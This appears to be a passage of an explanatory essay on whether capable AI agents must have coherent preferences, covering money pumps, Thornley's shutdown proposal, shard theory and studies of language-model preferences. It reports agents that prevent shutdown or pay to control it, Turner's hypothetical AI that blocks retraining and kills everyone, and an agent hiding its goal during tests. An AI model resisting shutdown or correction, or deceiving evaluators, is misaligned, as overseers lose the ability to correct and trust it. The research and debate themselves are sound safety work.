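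Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither might be exactly indifferent, in which case adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they violate completeness because they have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. The agent prefers the egg (A) to a slightly worse egg (A-minus) but has no preference between the album (B) and either egg. It swaps A for B and then B for A-minus, although it could have kept A. Its preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. Thornley points out that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so once it has given up A for B, it keeps B.

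He also proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its offers and later choices. An agent that gives up A for a later choice must have foreseen at least one outcome there that is not worse than A, and the policy permits that outcome. The agent cannot prefer a forbidden option to this outcome, because every forbidden option is worse than A, and by transitivity the outcome would then be worse than A too.

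In reply to a comment, Thornley limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option. Without this limit, someone who gave up $100 for a promising gamble and won nothing would have to refuse a consolation prize of $99.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump in which the agent's preferences do force the loss. Like his case against resolute choice, it relies on the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters. Thornley answers that the coherence argument has to work as a prediction of what advanced AI will do, and an AI may well take its past choices into account. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an AI that remembers turning down A can avoid the loss.

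Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an agent also follows a dominated strategy when it forgoes free money. He asked for an example of an agent that does something incoherent without being dominated in either way. Wentworth's original committee is not such an example, as Thornley had noted. If it starts with A and is offered first B and then an improved egg, A-plus, it refuses the first swap and never reaches the second. It does so because of its veto rule, under which it keeps what it has unless it prefers the immediate alternative. An agent with the same preferences could look ahead, see that B leads to A-plus, and accept both swaps. The contract argument applies only to the veto rule, so it does not show that every agent with preferential gaps could gain by closing them.

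### Petersen's theorem and the mule

Petersen (2023) formalizes this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. As it carries out its plan, it avoids switching to anything worse than an earlier option. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen, and that it can do this without acting against its preferences.

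The contract between Alice and Bob offers better odds rather than a sure gain, but an agent with preferential gaps can accept it too. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances of outcomes the agent likes better. A single diner might prefer pepperoni to mushroom but be unable to rank anchovy against either. The contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 40% and replaces a 40% chance of mushroom with a 40% chance of pepperoni. The diner should therefore prefer the contract, even without ranking mushroom against anchovy.

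An agent can thus avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences. Anyone who expects capable agents to have complete preferences needs another reason. One possible reason is simplicity, since a maximizer with complete preferences does not have to keep track of what it has turned down. Supporting that reason would take evidence that training tends to find simpler agents.

Wentworth replied to Petersen that the gaps in the agent's preferences close anyway, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference for hay when it set out and might walk to the water if offered the same choice again.

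Petersen also proves limits on how far repeated choices can close the gaps. No gaps close if the agent meets only options it considered at the start. New options may allow some gaps to close, but if the options fall into several groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, it remains free to choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

### An off switch that the agent leaves alone

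Thornley's interest in preferential gaps comes from the problem of shutting AI down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems, about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone else will. The agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. If it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with it pressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

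An agent with complete preferences leaves the shutdown button alone only if it is exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and the smallest improvement to either outcome would end that indifference. A preferential gap can survive small improvements, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent prefers three coins to one if it will run until noon either way, but has no preference between three coins by noon and five by evening, even if the five become six.

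Thornley adds a rule for gambles to stop the agent from choosing arbitrarily to tamper with the button. Roughly, the agent rejects an option that is worse for at least one shutdown time and better for none. Paying a coin to block the button would leave the agent a coin poorer whether it shuts down at noon or in the evening, so the agent rejects that option.

A contract like Alice and Bob's could undo this. Suppose that on half of all days the agent collects four coins if it stops at noon and two if it runs until evening, and on the other days these amounts are reversed. If people press the button at noon on half the days of each kind, the agent averages three coins whether it stops at noon or in the evening. If it instead pays a tenth of a coin each day to ensure a noon shutdown on the first kind of day and prevent one on the second, it averages 3.9 coins for either shutdown time. An agent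 that considers each day separately still refuses to pay, but one that commits in advance to a plan for all days gains by paying to control when it is shut down.

Wentworth raised a similar worry with Petersen. He suggested that a subagent that favours outcomes with the button pressed might trade with one that favours outcomes with it unpressed. Petersen replied that an agent with preferential gaps need not contain such parts, but granted that collusion would be a major hurdle for anyone building an agent out of subagents. Another commenter thought that a single agent could notice how its preferences divide and make the same bargain with itself. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both the rule for plans and the rest of Thornley's conditions.

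More recent work is divided on whether incomplete preferences are the right tool. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Each option combines an act with a setting that turns the AI off or leaves it on. The model requires that preferences among acts and preferences about the setting do not depend on each other.

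Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be so hard. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to, because its preferences can depend on whether somebody has asked. This explains obedience fairly well once the request has been made, but it helps less with an agent that can prevent the request, as a dog might by learning to eat where its owner can't see. That was the difficulty in MIRI's exercise with the two utility functions.

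Thorstad's other objection is that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose "a high safety tax" on performance. Thornley's training method reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats a shutdown time it chose recently, so the agent does best by varying the time at random and collecting as much as it can before each shutdown. Cullen and colleagues have tested the approach in gridworlds (simple simulated mazes). Thornley's side has to show that such agents stay useful and keep the gaps in their preferences in much richer settings. Researchers could test the merger argument directly by offering a trained agent the two kinds of day described above, letting it commit to a plan in advance, and seeing whether it starts giving something up to control the button.

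## An AI trained on diamonds, and tests of language models

Shard theory, an account by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, concerns how a trained system gets its preferences, which are fixed in the example of Alice and Bob's pizza contract. According to the theory, rewards strengthen whatever processes in the agent led to them, rather than giving the agent a single goal. Each of these processes goes on influencing decisions in similar situations, and each such influence is called a shard. For example, someone may want pretzels whenever they pass an open bag and never think of them otherwise.

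In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), DragonGod finds support for the theory in animals. Fear, play and friendship helped the ancestors of today's mammals reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake. DragonGod concludes that maximizing one fixed utility function is probably an unnatural way for an intelligent system to work. The evidence is relevant, but it comes from animals, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about agents that have undergone much stronger optimization.

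### Turner's diamond story

Researchers at MIRI posed the problem of building an AI that reliably maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner described how fairly ordinary training might produce an AI that at least makes a great many diamonds. He invented details to make the story concrete, and thought language models were a more likely route to advanced AI than the robot he described.

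The developers first train a network to predict data about the world and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. Once the network has learned what a diamond is, the developers reward it for approaching diamonds. Since it already has the concept, a small change to the network is enough to produce a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it". To keep it from learning to approach anything shiny, they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize it for approaching those. At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training, so it cannot pretend to value diamonds.

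The developers next train the agent on mazes, chess games and harder tasks, each of which ends beside a diamond. The agent also develops shards for winning games, gaining power and pleasing people. But every reward involves a diamond, so the diamond shard becomes the strongest and is active in most situations. The developers also penalize the agent for taking two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. This pushes it towards maximizing the expected number of diamonds.

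Eventually the agent understands its own training and blocks updates that would make it care less about diamonds, just as MIRI's titanium-cube AI would protect its goal. MIRI sees this as a danger, but Turner relies on it to keep the goal intact as the AI becomes smarter. His AI also kills everyone, which he allows because the exercise is only about whether it keeps caring about diamonds.

The shards still conflict. One might make the agent go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others, when it could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. Turner expects the shards to remove such conflicts in a "values handshake", much like Alice and Bob's contract, and to settle into one stable utility function.

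### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares doubted that this training would produce general intelligence. He argued that training only on diamonds would produce a robot that heads for diamonds and never learns to think. If the developers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the chess games and mazes already require thought, and agreed that they would create other shards. He suggested that the agent could pick up skilled routines by imitating people and then learn from rewards when to use each one. Similarly, simple statistical formulas can beat human experts because experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly.

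Soares also expected the agent to learn to care about correlates of diamonds. These might be glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond rather than the diamond's existence. Turner asked why it would care about these instead of diamonds, rather than in addition to them. He thought the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and counted this among the main ways his story could go wrong, but he expected relatively simple changes to training to solve the problem.

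Soares also objected that nobody can tell which values will survive once the agent reflects on them. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some of them might drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this conflict could resolve it by caring more about distant people or by caring less about the people in front of them. The strength of a feeling does not determine whether it survives reflection either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, but decide on reflection that the unease is right.

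Turner answered that an agent choosing a new utility function would predict the consequences, and a strong diamond shard would steer it away from any function that led to few diamonds. He thought a shard was most at risk if it directly opposed other powerful shards and had little influence on reflection, which might be true of the taste for mockery. Shards for making diamonds and making staples would compete only for materials, and could share them. He still considered the objection a real worry.

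His answer works if the diamond shard is strong when the agent decides what to become, which the story largely assumes. In Turner's own list of shards, the power-seeking shard is also active in most situations, and it may be more closely tied to planning than the diamond shard is. A commenter suggested that the shards involved in reflection would treat the others as urges to manage, much as a person might treat a craving for ice cream. Turner also left open what happens when the agent's picture of itself changes. If it has always thought of itself as a robot and then discovers that it runs on servers in many places, it is unclear what being near a diamond would mean to it.

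### One utility function, but perhaps not a simple one

Soares added that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, because people could learn from a solution how to aim AI at a target in general, even if the solution needed unlimited computing power. They would not learn this from an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while pursuing much else. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve MIRI's problem and thought working on it was a mistake. In a note added to the story in December 2022, he called it extremely hard and "anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimizing a single quantity like diamonds.

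Yet when a reader asked whether shard-based agents would eventually become something like expected-utility maximizers, Turner said that a wide range of them would. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work. The daydreaming leaves it with fewer of both, so both shards favour a change. But he regards the resulting utility function as a measure that the agent makes for its own purposes. In his view, the shards would reject a function if they could foresee that maximizing it would fill the universe with things that barely resemble dogs and diamonds. The reader still worried that the shards might choose badly, that competition might force them to merge before they were ready, and that even a function that suited the shards perfectly might not suit people.

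Turner and Yudkowsky therefore agree on much of the mechanism, and Yudkowsky's thesis covers only agents that are "sufficiently optimized". They disagree about which values survive and whether the result resembles the paperclips and titanium cubes of MIRI's examples. A utility function that rewards dogs, diamonds and chess victories is as coherent as one that counts paperclips. An AI with many goals is not necessarily safer, since it can also use resources that people need, but its goals are more likely to include something people care about.

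Some defenders of shard theory expect less merging than this. One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argued that agents will fix the conflicts they care about without becoming maximizers in every situation, because that change would go against their present preferences. Another replied that such agents might still build a separate AI that is a maximizer. Researchers could test part of this by training an agent to have several context-dependent preferences that sometimes conflict, then checking whether further training on unrelated tasks makes it trade them off at the same rate in every context.

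### Utility functions fitted to language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn in many different contexts, and researchers can ask them to choose between the same two things as often as they like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

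They then gave every outcome *o* an average utility μ(*o*) and a variance σ²(*o*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the pizza diner's, compared with 25% for choices made by tossing a coin.

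Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their strongly held preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes.

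This is roughly the trend Yudkowsky would expect. But the models' stated preferences were mostly about outcomes that would never happen, so the models lost nothing by being inconsistent. His claim is about agents that do lose something. It would have stronger support if experiments showed that the same utilities predict what models do when their choices have consequences.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, went some way towards this by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The newest, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency). Some models, however, tended to favour the option listed first, or the one listed second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation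 was −0.60. For choices among professional tasks, it shrank to −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be chance with only 13 models left. Wang and colleagues argue that a bias towards one position is also a form of incoherence. A trader could certainly exploit it by always listing the losing trade in the favoured position.

Utilities can also fit a model's choices well but have little influence on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside. But according to Wang and colleagues, their attempts to use these preferences to improve the models' work had no reliable effect.

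### Preferences tested by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes shows much. Suppose a model prefers the partial recovery of an endangered frog to a new town library, and a full recovery to a partial one. It should then prefer the full recovery to the library. If it chooses the library, its preferences are circular.

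The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passes on a ladder and comparison statement if it chooses each version at least as often as any worse one. The tests covered 16 configurations of models from 2026 and earlier, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The pass rate averaged 59.5%, with 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had been through only the first stage of training. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

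Larger models did not reliably pass more often. With reasoning off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. It also raised the rate slightly for Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for another version of GLM-4.5. Models did worst on statements about religion and personal freedom.

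A model can fail the test because of a single changed answer out of 20, even if its choices otherwise follow the ladder closely, as most did. But a model that always gives the same answer, regardless of the ladder, passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and also the smallest share of comparisons with a clear upward trend. This could mean that its preferences are firm or that it barely takes the differences into account.

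These failures are closer to Yudkowsky's examples than most measurements are, because a trader could in principle turn the frog cycle into a money pump. They would count against his claim if they persisted in models trained on tasks that penalized such cycles. So far, they show that capable models can keep inconsistencies that their training may never have penalized, which his thesis allows.

The way researchers combine answers also matters. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They collected the answers between January and April 2026 with reasoning switched off. Each set of questions compared seven kinds of violation in all 21 pairs. In 36 of 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would fit a single ranking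 in about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random. But in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or changed whether one existed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the two orders in which options are presented, though not over different scenarios, so its fitted utilities may be more consistent than the choices a model makes in any one conversation.

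### What "The Hot Mess of AI" measures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in a different sense. They asked whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. The paper's measure, which the revised version calls error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors come entirely from variance.

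Hägele and colleagues ran the study in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. A short argument may be able to support only one answer to a question while a long argument can support several, so the pattern might have little to do with the models.

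The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

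Critics objected that this is weak evidence about coherence in Yudkowsky's sense. Suppose two models repeatedly estimate the length of a 100 cm table. The first always answers 90, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. The second answers 99 half the time and 101 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 1. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1, the highest possible, although its total error is a hundred times smaller. A diner who pays every evening to trade one pizza for another until he is back to the first makes the same mistake each time, so he scores as fully coherent.

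RobertM made the general point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), noting that a rock is also coherent by this measure. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player could look incoherent. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

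Another commenter defended the study's relevance, arguing that a capable agent with a fixed wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction each time, so scattered errors are some evidence that a model is not such an agent. This is a fair point about the models in the study, but it is weaker as a forecast, because an agent hiding its goal could behave well during tests and make only small, scattered mistakes.

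The finding about longer tasks is more relevant to Ngo's imagined AI, which does good work for days but can't stay coherent over a month. If long tasks led very capable agents to undo their own work predictably, and this continued after training had penalized it, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view. A test would have to follow an agent through a single long project and record what it loses through its reversals, as with the trader who starts with five apples and ends up with four.
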